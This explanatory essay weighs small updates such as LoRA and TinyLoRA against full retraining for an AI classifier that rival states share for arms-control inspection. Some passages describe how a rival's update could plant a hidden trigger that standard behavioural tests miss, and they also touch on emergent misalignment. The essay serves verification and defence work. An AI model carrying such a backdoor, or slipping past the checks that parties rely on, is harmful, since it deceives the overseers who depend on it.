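# Small Updates versus Full Retraining for an AI Model That Several Parties Must Trust

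## What can be changed in a shared model, and what the parties need to check

Developers change AI models after release to correct errors, add knowledge or remove unwanted behaviour. They can make a small update, which alters the model only within set limits, or retrain the whole model from the start. A company that owns its model chooses between these mostly on cost and quality. But when several parties who do not trust one another have examined, accepted and come to rely on a model, each has to decide whether it can still accept the model after a change, which a rival may have proposed.

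### A shared model and a wrong label

Suppose two rival states agree to limit their nuclear forces and use one AI model to classify satellite images of each other's bases. State A builds a new type of storage facility, and the model labels it a warehouse. Both states accept that the label is wrong. State A's engineers, who know the building best, offer to prepare a correction. State B wants the correction too, but has to consider that the update could also make the model slightly worse at spotting State A's mobile launchers, by accident or by design.

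Parts of this case are close to real proposals. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no follow-on treaty (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). A few months earlier, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) had proposed keeping the treaty's limits and replacing its on-site inspections with satellites. AI-assisted radar and optical imagery would detect, classify and count nuclear bombers, and algorithms would alert remote inspectors to unusual activity around weapons stores. The paper does not propose that both sides use the same model, and each state could run its own.

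One reason to share a model is that it could act as a trusted third party between people who will not show each other their data. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes running such a model in a sealed computing environment, called a trusted capable model environment. In the paper's simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs (whole numbers of a fixed size) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). Each submits a private figure, and only an approved answer leaves the environment. Two states could in principle submit images on the same terms.

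The security of a cryptographic protocol rests on mathematical assumptions, but a correct answer in such an arrangement depends on the exact model used. Another model, given the same prompt and limits, may answer differently. Shumailov and colleagues therefore require a way for users to verify that the correct model, prompt and limits are in force. They also require that the model retain nothing from the data it processes, so the shared model cannot learn the new facility type through use. Any correction has to come from outside as a new version, which the parties have not agreed to.

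In early 2025 Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the guarantees they wanted were "currently not available". *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) now describes a first prototype. It runs three open language models of 7 to 9 billion weights inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that outside software can neither read nor alter. Duddu and He left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on to make each model resist leaking private inputs. The protected hardware computes and signs a hash of the weights, a short digital fingerprint, so that every party can check which combination of base model and add-on produced an answer. The parties must still trust the hardware's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and a rival state may be unwilling to do so. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted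 Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that needs no processor trusted by both sides, but the device records what enters and leaves a data centre and does not run a shared model.

A hash can prove that the computer is running the approved baseline, the exact version that all parties last examined and accepted as a whole. It can't help them judge whether a proposed replacement is acceptable, because changing one weight out of eight billion produces a completely different hash, just as retraining the entire model does.

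There is no public sign that any rival states share a model of this kind, so the inspection case is still hypothetical. Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western contributors, finds that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes includes a data centre that both sides have verified, which would be a suitable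 place to keep a shared model.

The evidence on updates therefore comes mostly from ordinary language models whose developers did not have to convince a rival to trust the model, and from the regulation of products that change after approval. Some of these results apply to a jointly governed model more than others.

### Ways to change a model, from narrowest to widest

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers that determine the result, and they are arranged in tables called matrices. Training sets the weights using a program that feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples,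 which for State A's facility might be a few hundred labelled images.

Model editing has the narrowest aim, which is to change the model's answer to a specific question. Engineers calculate a direct change to chosen weights, as in the experiments with thousands of successive edits. Researchers developed the technique for facts that language models state in text, so it is better suited to changing what a model says a state keeps in a certain type of building than to changing how it recognises that building in an image.

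An adapter is a separate add-on to the model. Training sets the numbers in the add-on while the original weights stay frozen, and the model runs with both together. The most common kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. In targeted fine-tuning, engineers overwrite the existing weights in chosen layers by training them further, and leave the other layers unchanged. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) covers a similar method, in which training changes a sparse selection of weights. Edits, adapters and targeted fine-tuning all count here as small updates because, by design, they restrict the change to few trainable numbers or few places in the model.

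Full fine-tuning lifts that restriction, so every weight may change. It still starts from the approved baseline, and a short run may leave most weights close to their original values. In full retraining, engineers run the whole training process again from the beginning rather than from the baseline, using revised data or methods. They might, for instance, add images of the new facility to the original collection. The old and new models may share a design and most of their data, but comparing them weight by weight is of little use because quite different weights can produce the same ability.

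People often confuse full fine-tuning with full retraining. The difference matters here because most experiments compare adapters only with full fine-tuning, since training a large model from the start costs too much to repeat for a comparison. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks, and its review of earlier work compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. The review reports, for example, that LoRA better limits forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training. That finding is useful to State B if the alternative is full fine-tuning, but it does not show how an adapter would compare with a retrained model, which would have seen the old images again alongside the new ones.

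### The arithmetic of a low-rank adapter

*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, starts from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is simpler than the model itself. If so, there is no need to train a separate adjustment for every weight. LoRA builds the adjustment to a matrix by multiplying two thin ones:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the original matrix, which stays frozen, and W is the matrix the model effectively uses. B has as many rows as W₀ but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W₀. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix. Engineers choose α to set the strength of the update, and He and colleagues explain that dividing by r keeps that strength from depending mainly on the rank. The parties would have to record α along with A and B, since doubling α doubles the change.

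Take a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B contains 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A contains 16 × 4,096 = 65,536. Training therefore sets 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of what full fine-tuning could change in the same matrix. The count grows in proportion to the rank:

| Rank | Trainable numbers | Share of 16,777,216 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
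| 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

These figures count trainable numbers, not altered weights. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. Their product fills the entire 4,096 by 4,096 grid, and each cell is one number from B times one number from A. Training 8,192 numbers can therefore change all 16.8 million weights, though only in a tightly coordinated pattern. A reviewer has less to read, but most of the matrix may have changed. A low rank does not by itself guarantee a small effect on behaviour.

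Calling an update an "adapter" does not guarantee that it is small. According to *LoRA*, applying its adapter method to all weight matrices and raising the rank to that of the original matrices roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning. An agreement that permitted only adapters would therefore permit almost any change unless it also fixed the rank and named the matrices.

### Keeping an adapter separate, merging it and taking it out

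Engineers can keep the adapter in its own file. The computer then passes each input through W₀ and through the adapter and adds the two results. The approved baseline stays unchanged on disk, the parties can check its hash at any time, and switching off the adapter restores the baseline's behavior. The same holds for other add-ons that leave the base untouched. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) places a different type of adapter after selected layers to make a language model lose chosen knowledge, and removing that adapter restores the original computation.

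Alternatively, engineers can merge the adapter into the model by calculating W once and storing it in place of W₀. This works because the adapter runs alongside the original matrix and their outputs are added with no further operation in between. A merged model runs as fast as the original, whereas a separate adapter needs some extra calculation on every input. That is a good reason for ordinary developers to merge, but it creates a problem for rival parties, because the merged file no longer shows which part is baseline and which part is update. A party that kept its own copy of the baseline can subtract it to recover the change. *LoRA* notes that subtracting BA from the merged weights likewise recovers W₀. However, computers round the numbers they store, so the recovered matrix may differ from the original in the last digits. The difference would rarely affect behaviour, but it would be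 enough to break the hash match, so the parties would do better to keep the baseline file itself.

Both methods become more awkward once there is a second adapter. Suppose the states approve one adapter in March for the new storage facility and another in June for images from a new radar satellite, and the June adapter is trained with the March adapter active. In September they discover mislabelled images in the March training data and remove that adapter. Removing it is easy, but it leaves the baseline plus the June adapter, a combination that nobody trained or tested. The June adapter was trained to correct the errors the model made with the March adapter in place, so it may not work properly without it. The mislabelled images may also still affect the June adapter, because they influenced those errors.

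*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a method for exactly removing the influence of deleted training data, and this dependence is built into it. The method divides the data into slices and trains a different set of LoRA layers on each in turn, so each new layer's numbers depend on its own slice and every earlier one. To delete data in the third slice, the method has to switch off the layers trained on that slice and all later ones. By the same logic, removing the March adapter cleanly means also discarding the June adapter and training it again. The shortcut could do very little harm in a given case, but the parties would have to test for it.

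Training the two adapters independently, each on the untouched baseline, avoids this dependence, but someone still has to combine them, commonly through a weighted sum of the two updates. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) cites earlier work indicating that adapters merge poorly when their weights are highly aligned. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that merging LoRA-adapted models is harder than merging fully fine-tuned ones and often reduces performance considerably. Both papers concern the merged model's task performance rather than its approval. Even so, State B could have good evidence for accepting each adapter but none about the two combined.

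### What State B has to find out

State B can put any proposed change, large or small, to four tests.

Reviewability is how well a party that did not make a change can establish what the change does, given the time and access that party has. Forgetting is the most familiar risk. After training on the new facility, the model may do worse on the old missile silos, and researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Unexpected broad generalization occurs when training on a narrow task changes behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. Its best-known form is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task becomes harmful much more widely.

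Cumulative drift is the total difference between the current model and the approved baseline after a series of updates. Suppose a rule lets each update lower accuracy on mobile launchers by up to half a percentage point relative to the previous version. Twenty updates could all pass and leave the model ten points less accurate on mobile launchers than the one the states accepted. A baseline comparison, which also tests each new version against the approved baseline, would reveal the loss early, but only if the tests cover mobile launchers.

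A reviewer can apply these tests by inspecting the training data and recipe, the changed weights, or the resulting behaviour. Each requires a different kind of access, and finding no problems in one does not rule out problems in the others.

The data and recipe consist of the images, their labels, the training settings and the code. A human team can check a few hundred images and could well catch a wrong label, but it cannot check the entire training collection behind a large model, which gives a small update a clear advantage over full retraining. State B would still need proof that State A really ran the training it declared. One option is replay, which means rerunning recorded training steps. Another obstacle is political. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that demonstrates compliance may also make a state less secure. For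 example, satellite images in a training set could reveal how sharp a state's sensors are, and State A may refuse to share them for that reason alone.

Inspecting the weights can show exactly which numbers changed and, for an adapter, the rank of the change. Working out what the change means is far harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where radiation detectors could tell one type of missile from another by its neutron signature. AI has no such instrument. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to break neural networks into parts people can understand, but their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

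State B can still test the model's behaviour without understanding the weights or seeing the training images, by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the answers. However, this can miss changes that affect only inputs State B doesn't test. If State A had trained the model to overlook launchers parked beside a particular arrangement of vehicles, thousands of ordinary test images would not reveal it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. In the inspection case, this would mean letting State B's people into the building where State A trains the update, but satellites were used precisely to avoid such visits.

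## What mathematics says about small changes and long series of them

An agreement can cap the rank of an adapter and name the matrices it may change. Both rules restrict how engineers build an update, but State B wants to know how the update affects the model's verdicts. The two are only loosely related mathematically, so an update can make a small change to the weights and have a large effect on the verdicts, or the reverse.

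### Four measures of size

The size of an update can mean its number of trainable values, its rank, its norm or the change in behaviour it causes. The norm measures how large the change to a matrix is. Engineers use several norms, and the most helpful one here is the largest singular value. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. Let ΔW be the update to one matrix and x the list of numbers that enters it. The update shifts the matrix's output by ΔWx, and

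‖ΔWx‖ ≤ σ_max × ‖x‖

where the double bars stand for length and σ_max is the largest singular value of ΔW. Rank does not appear in the formula. A rank-1 update with a singular value of 50 can shift the output by up to 50 times the length of the input. A full-rank update whose 4,096 singular values all equal 0.01 can never shift it by more than a hundredth of that length.

A low-rank update can have a larger effect than a full-rank one that changes each weight by the same amount. Suppose training changes every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 0.001. If every weight increases, the update has rank 1 and its one nonzero singular value is 4,096 × 0.001, or about 4.1. If the signs are random, the update almost certainly has full rank, but its largest singular value is only about 0.13, because most of the small changes cancel. The rank-1 update can therefore have about 32 times the effect on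 an input.

The formula covers a single matrix. Later layers can amplify or shrink the shift, and a classifier's output changes only if the final score crosses a threshold. A tiny update can therefore change how an image is classified if its score was already near the threshold, while even a large update has no effect if it acts only along directions in which the images have no component.

The parties therefore also have to measure behaviour directly. With yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two versions give different verdicts. It depends on the inputs as well as the models, so a rate measured on warehouses in summer is weak evidence about mobile launchers in snow. Even an update of the lowest possible rank can change behaviour a great deal. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters.

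### An update of 13 numbers

The most striking demonstration of how few trainable values an update needs came in February 2026. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA. It starts by splitting each original weight matrix into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along them, and keeps only the strongest two. An update that merely recombines those two directions needs a grid of 2 × 2 numbers. TinyLoRA builds this grid as a weighted sum of fixed random grids and trains only the weights in that sum:

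W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the frozen original matrix, and the P's are the random grids. Training sets only the v's, which many matrices share, so a handful of numbers can alter matrices throughout the network.

Morris and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7.6 billion weights, using the school-level maths word problems in GSM8K. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They suggest that imitation forces a model to absorb every detail of a solution, relevant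 or not, whereas a right-or-wrong signal carries little information but most of it is useful.

They also trained the model on harder problems and gave it six maths tests. Before this training, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, rather than 76%, because the set-up differs.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
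| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen numbers produced two-thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their full gain, so a fixed cap on how many numbers can be trained would restrict behaviour less as models grow.

In a later re-test, *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) measured the same model at 90.9% on GSM8K before training, and training up to 16 numbers added at most 0.4 points. Much of the original 15-point gain may therefore have been ability that the first test set-up failed to bring out. The paper also tested the base version, Qwen2.5-7B, which has not had the extra training that makes a model follow instructions. When the computer picked each word at random according to the model's probabilities, training 16 numbers raised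 the GSM8K score by 12.7 points from 64.9%. When the computer always took the most probable word, the score started at 88% and rose by half a point. Three models from other families, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, gained at most 1.9 points from training four numbers or fewer.

This fits Morris and colleagues' own theory that the model already had the knowledge and only its style of answering had to change. If so, a 13-number update would probably suit State A badly. Its engineers want to teach the model about a building it has never seen, and training on labelled images is usually supervised. Most of the evidence so far also comes from maths, although *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to adjust how high a robot carries objects.

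### What a reviewer learns from 13 numbers

State B could read such an update in a few seconds and learn almost nothing from the values. Each value is a weight on grids of random numbers, so it has no meaning apart from the original model. A reviewer who saw that the seventh value was 0.04 could not tell whether it affected the model's arithmetic, its handling of launchers or the length of its answers.

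Having only 13 numbers still helps in two ways. They fit in 26 bytes, which is too little space to store a photograph or a long list of coordinates. State B can also set each number to zero in turn and rerun its tests, which takes 13 runs in total. Doing the same for the 131,072 numbers in a rank-16 adapter would be impractical.

But a very short update can still switch a behavior on or off. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of the models Kulkarni and colleagues trained, often got stuck repeating itself. An update of two numbers raised its GSM8K score by 27.3 points from 41.5%, in part by suppressing these loops. The arithmetic does not prevent another very short update from causing a fault.

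Limiting the number of trained values does not limit the norm either, so an agreement would have to limit the norm separately. Kulkarni and colleagues divided the learning rate, which sets how far training moves each value per step, by the square root of the number of trained values. As a result, the greatest norm, or length, that the whole list of values could reach was about the same for one value as for 256.

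### A guarantee for highly compressed updates

The best theoretical argument for small updates is that an update described in few bits can memorise little of its training data. A model that has only memorised its training examples does well on them and badly on new ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) turn this idea into a numerical guarantee for language models in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

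The reasoning starts from the fact that C bits can describe at most 2^C different updates. A bad update might score well on m randomly drawn examples by luck, but the chance of that falls exponentially as m grows. If m is large enough compared with C, it is unlikely that even one of the possible updates has been so lucky. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average score on new cases is no lower than the training score minus

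Δ × (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Δ is the range of the score, which is 1 for right-or-wrong answers, and n is the number of attempts per problem.

To make C small, Zhu and colleagues first trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter on a model with 4 billion weights. They then trained a TinyLoRA update of 3,984 numbers to imitate it, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The compressed updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, at most a kilobyte, and kept 84–97% of the larger adapter's accuracy. For the maths update, C was 7,726 and m was 456,285. At 95% confidence the formula gives a gap of about 8.6 percentage points, and estimating the training score from a sample of problems adds about 2.2 points. Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11 points below the measured accuracy but always above the original model's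 accuracy.

Such a guarantee would do little for State A's correction. With 300 labelled images, even a 26-byte update allows a gap of about 51 points between accuracy in training and accuracy on new images, so 95% in training would guarantee only 44% on new images. For a rank-16 adapter on a single 4,096-wide matrix, stored at 16 bits per number, reducing the gap to 10 points would take roughly 73 million images. Zhu and colleagues got no useful bound from ordinary adapters on their 4-billion-weight model, even at rank 1. They add that bounds based on norms are often useless too, because the weight matrices of practical networks have large singular values.

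The guarantee holds no matter how the engineers found the update, so State B would not have to trust State A's training method. But it also requires the examples to be random draws from the population it covers, and State A chooses its own images.

Most importantly, the bound covers only new cases of the same kind as the training data. A guarantee based on images of the storage facility does not extend to images of mobile launchers. When Zhu and colleagues tested each compressed update in the three areas it had not been trained for, nine of the twelve guaranteed scores were higher than the original model's accuracy. In the worst of the twelve, an update trained on database queries had a guaranteed maths score 4 points below the original model's accuracy.

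State B can get a guarantee about launchers by testing the finished model on labelled launcher images that State A has never seen. Zhu and colleagues prove that the compression term then drops out of the formula. For a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same image, 1,000 random test images leave a gap of about 3.9 points at 95% confidence. That figure is the same for a 13-number update, a full-rank update and a model retrained from scratch. If State B has good secret test images, the size of the update does not affect this guarantee, but State B has to replace the images once State A could have learned from the results.

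### How approved changes add up

A limit on each update constrains the total change less as the series grows. The rank of a sum can be as large as the sum of the ranks, so 256 updates of rank 16 can add up to a full-rank change to a 4,096-wide matrix. Engineers can split any change to that matrix into 256 such updates, including the difference between the baseline and a retrained model of the same design. A rank limit on each update therefore slows the parties down, but it doesn't restrict which model they can eventually reach unless they also limit the total change.

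A series of small updates can also add up to a large norm, depending on their directions. The norm here is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes. Twenty updates, each with a norm of 1, have a combined norm of 20 if they all point the same way, about 4.5 if their directions are perpendicular to one another, and zero if they cancel. This growth is a known problem when engineers edit a model repeatedly.

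Suppose each of 20 updates changes 0.5% of the previous version's yes-or-no verdicts on a set of images. If no verdict changes twice, the final model differs from the baseline on 10% of images. If the changes are independent, some verdicts change twice and return to their original value, so the expected disagreement with the baseline after k updates is (1 − 0.99^k)/2, or 9.1% after 20 updates.

| Updates so far | Greatest possible disagreement with baseline | Disagreement if flips are independent |
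|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 9.1% |

When the new model disagrees with the baseline, the baseline may be the one that is wrong. But if the baseline was right 95% of the time and the two models disagree on 10% of cases, at most half of those disagreements can be corrections, so the new model's accuracy must be between 85% and 95%.

The parties can add up disagreement rates in this way because the rates obey the triangle inequality, which means the rate between the first version and the last is never more than the sum of the rates between successive versions. If the current model and the baseline classify an image differently, at least one update must have changed its classification. The rule holds only if the parties measure every rate on the same set of inputs, so they would have to fix that set in advance.

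Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far training has moved a model's probabilities, does not obey the rule. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probability of each outcome, and averages these using the old probabilities. Suppose the baseline gives a certain image a 50% chance of showing a launcher, the next version 10% and the one after that 1%. The divergence is 0.51 for the first step and 0.14 for the second, for a total of 0.66 when the unrounded values are added. The divergence directly from the baseline to the last version is 1.61. The second step's divergence is small because its average gives "launcher" a weight of only 10%, the middle version's probability, while the direct comparison uses the baseline's 50%.

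Many small steps make the problem worse. If a model's output follows a bell curve of fixed width and each update moves the centre by the same amount in the same direction, the divergence grows with the square of the total distance moved. After 20 updates it is 400 times that of one step, not 20 times. Parties that want to limit changes in probabilities as well as in verdicts could use total variation distance, the largest difference between two versions in the probability of any set of outcomes, which does obey the triangle inequality.

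### Comparing each version with the baseline

Suppose State B has 1,000 test images. A step-by-step test, which compares each version with the one before, would find about five changed verdicts per update, give or take two or three by chance. If more than five changes means rejection, an update exactly at the 0.5% limit fails nearly two times in five, and one that changes 0.8% of verdicts passes about one time in five.

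Comparing the model with the baseline after 20 updates would show about 91 changed verdicts if flips are independent, and about 100 at worst. Chance could not plausibly reduce that count to five. An overall limit of 2%, measured from the baseline, would stop the series at around the fifth update. Product regulators face a similar choice when they decide which earlier version to compare a changed product with.

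Running both versions on the same images also makes the test more precise. Kulkarni and colleagues scored each update on a fresh draw of 256 problems. They calculate that distinguishing two updates whose scores differ by half a percentage point would take 246 such evaluations of each, or about 63,000 answers per update. Much of the noise in those scores comes from differences between the problems drawn, and counting the verdicts that change on the same images avoids it.

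Some of the 91 changes will be ones the parties wanted, such as warehouses that the model now correctly labels as storage facilities. People have to look at the images to sort these from the rest, but 91 images are few enough to manage.

A low overall rate of change can hide many changes in one category. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 images show mobile launchers and each update may change five verdicts. Four approved updates could reverse all 20 launcher verdicts while only just reaching a 2% overall limit. State B therefore needs a separate limit for launchers and many more launcher images to test it. When a test on n images finds no changes, the true rate of change is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Such a test on 20 images rules out only rates above about 14%, and ruling out rates above 0.5% takes about 600 images.

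State B would also have to run these tests after the update, on the exact version about to enter service, even if the baseline passed every test and the update is only a few bytes long. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of a model's inputs and outputs before an update cannot guarantee how the model will behave afterwards.

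## Experiments on forgetting: adapters against full fine-tuning

Forgetting happens because a neural network's skills share weights. Many of the weights that help it recognise a storage facility also help it recognise launchers and silos, but training on facility images adjusts them only to reduce errors on those images. If an adjustment makes the network worse at telling a launcher from a lorry, the training won't correct it, because the examples contain no launchers.

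### How researchers measure forgetting

When a model learns several tasks in turn, the usual measure for each earlier task is

forgetting = accuracy just after learning the task − accuracy after the later tasks

Researchers average this over all tasks except the last. A negative value means later training helped. For broader abilities, such as a language model's command of English, they compare scores on standard tests before and after training, or measure how much worse the model has become at predicting ordinary text.

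These figures mean little without the score on the new task, because a model that hasn't learned anything new won't have forgotten anything either. Researchers train many versions with different settings and plot how much each has learned against how much it has kept. They then draw a line, called a Pareto frontier, through the versions that no other version beats on both counts. An adapter might forget less because it has a better frontier than full fine-tuning, or only because it sits at a point on the same frontier where the model learns less. In the second case, State A could get the same protection from full fine-tuning by training more gently.

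### Where the claim comes from

The best-known evidence that adapters forget less comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, on programming or mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw code or mathematical web pages, while others used much smaller sets of questions with answers. They measured forgetting by averaging the model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science.

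The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 256. The "kept" scores were measured at or near the end of training, and the "learned" scores are each method's best on a test of the new subject.

| Training data | Kept, LoRA | Kept, full | Learned, LoRA | Learned, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 0.617 | 0.545 | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.616 | 0.613 | 0.203 | 0.293 |
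| Maths questions and answers | 0.567 | 0.559 | 0.634 | 0.642 |

On raw code, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less. Its best result came from programming questions and answers, where the rank-256 adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning (0.498 against 0.497) and still forgot less. In mathematics, the two methods forgot almost the same amount, but full fine-tuning learned far more from the web pages. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for maths. Higher-rank LoRA adapters generally learned more and forgot more.

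The maths pages are mostly ordinary English sentences, which may be why training on them did so little damage. Pictures of a new building probably resemble a satellite model's earlier training images more than code resembles English. If so, the near tie in maths is a better guide to State A's correction than the large gap in code.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for an explanation in the weight matrices. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into parts, one for each singular value. Each part scales one input direction by its singular value and maps it to one output direction.

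They decomposed each matrix before and after training, then compared each of the ten strongest output directions of the new version with every output direction of the original. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A new direction is an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original direction falls below a chosen threshold. A direction can be unlike all the originals even though they span the whole space. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each of them.

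LoRA produced intruder dimensions in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. At rank 2,048, the maths-trained LoRA model had none. Among versions of RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, those with more intruder dimensions forgot more (rank correlation 0.97).

To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the top one in each matrix after training had finished:

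W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its output and input directions. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on maths at rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. In a control test, weakening an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting, although two-thirds of it remained in this example.

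### Learning one task after another

In these single-task experiments, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both learned the new task equally well. The result reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six language tasks in turn, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Both methods did equally well on the first task, but LoRA's performance on earlier tasks then fell much faster than full fine-tuning's. This happened at every rank and was worst at the lowest ranks. Each merged adapter left its own intruder dimensions in the weights, so they accumulated. If the two states insisted on very low ranks and merged every approved adapter, they could cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning would.

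*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports almost the opposite. Pandey trained BERT-base, another small language model, on four tasks in turn and repeated the sequence five times with each method. Average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with a rank-8 adapter. But the fully fine-tuned model finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

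These figures imply that the adapter had learned very little. The forgetting average covers the first three of the four tasks, so adding three-quarters of it to the final accuracy gives the average accuracy just after each task was learned. That comes to about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for the adapter. A model that always gave the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tests. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, but adapters usually need a higher one.

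In a six-task sequence, the adapter's average forgetting rose to 5.6 points. Most of that came from one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, where accuracy fell by about 36 points. Roughly 68% of the test pairs mean the same thing, so switching from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would lower accuracy by about 37 points. A failure like this would be hard to see in an average over many tasks.

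Pandey attributes the low forgetting to the frozen weights rather than to low rank. Forgetting was 13.2 points with 93.0% of the weights frozen and the rest trained normally, and 5.2 points with 95.1% frozen. It was 3.1 points when only the final classifying layer was trained. But a model with few trainable weights may also learn less, so this comparison could have the same weakness as the main one.

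Shuttleworth and colleagues also merged each update into the underlying weights after every task, while Pandey's explanation depends on those weights staying fixed. They retrained the final classifying layer for each task before testing the model on it, so they measured whether the rest of the model still held the information the task needed, whereas Pandey tested the current model's answers. The Shuttleworth experiment is the better guide for parties that merge each update, partly because both methods in it had learned the first task equally well.

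Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest keeping many adapters separate. That works well when the operator knows which task an input belongs to. But a satellite image has no label saying whether it shows a launcher or a warehouse, so the states would need another approved rule for choosing between the March and June adapters.

### The learning-rate objection

Biderman and colleagues compared the methods, each at the learning rate that taught the new subject best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, point out that full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower rate. They trained GPT-2-small, a model with about 124 million weights, at a range of rates and saved versions along the way. For every LoRA version, they found a fully fine-tuned version that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the rate that was best for learning,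 they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' pattern, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Their result also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. Full fine-tuning had the best trade-off when it used the same optimizer as the model's original training. Liu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the damage from updating one matrix is roughly proportional to

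½ × average of ‖ΔWx‖²

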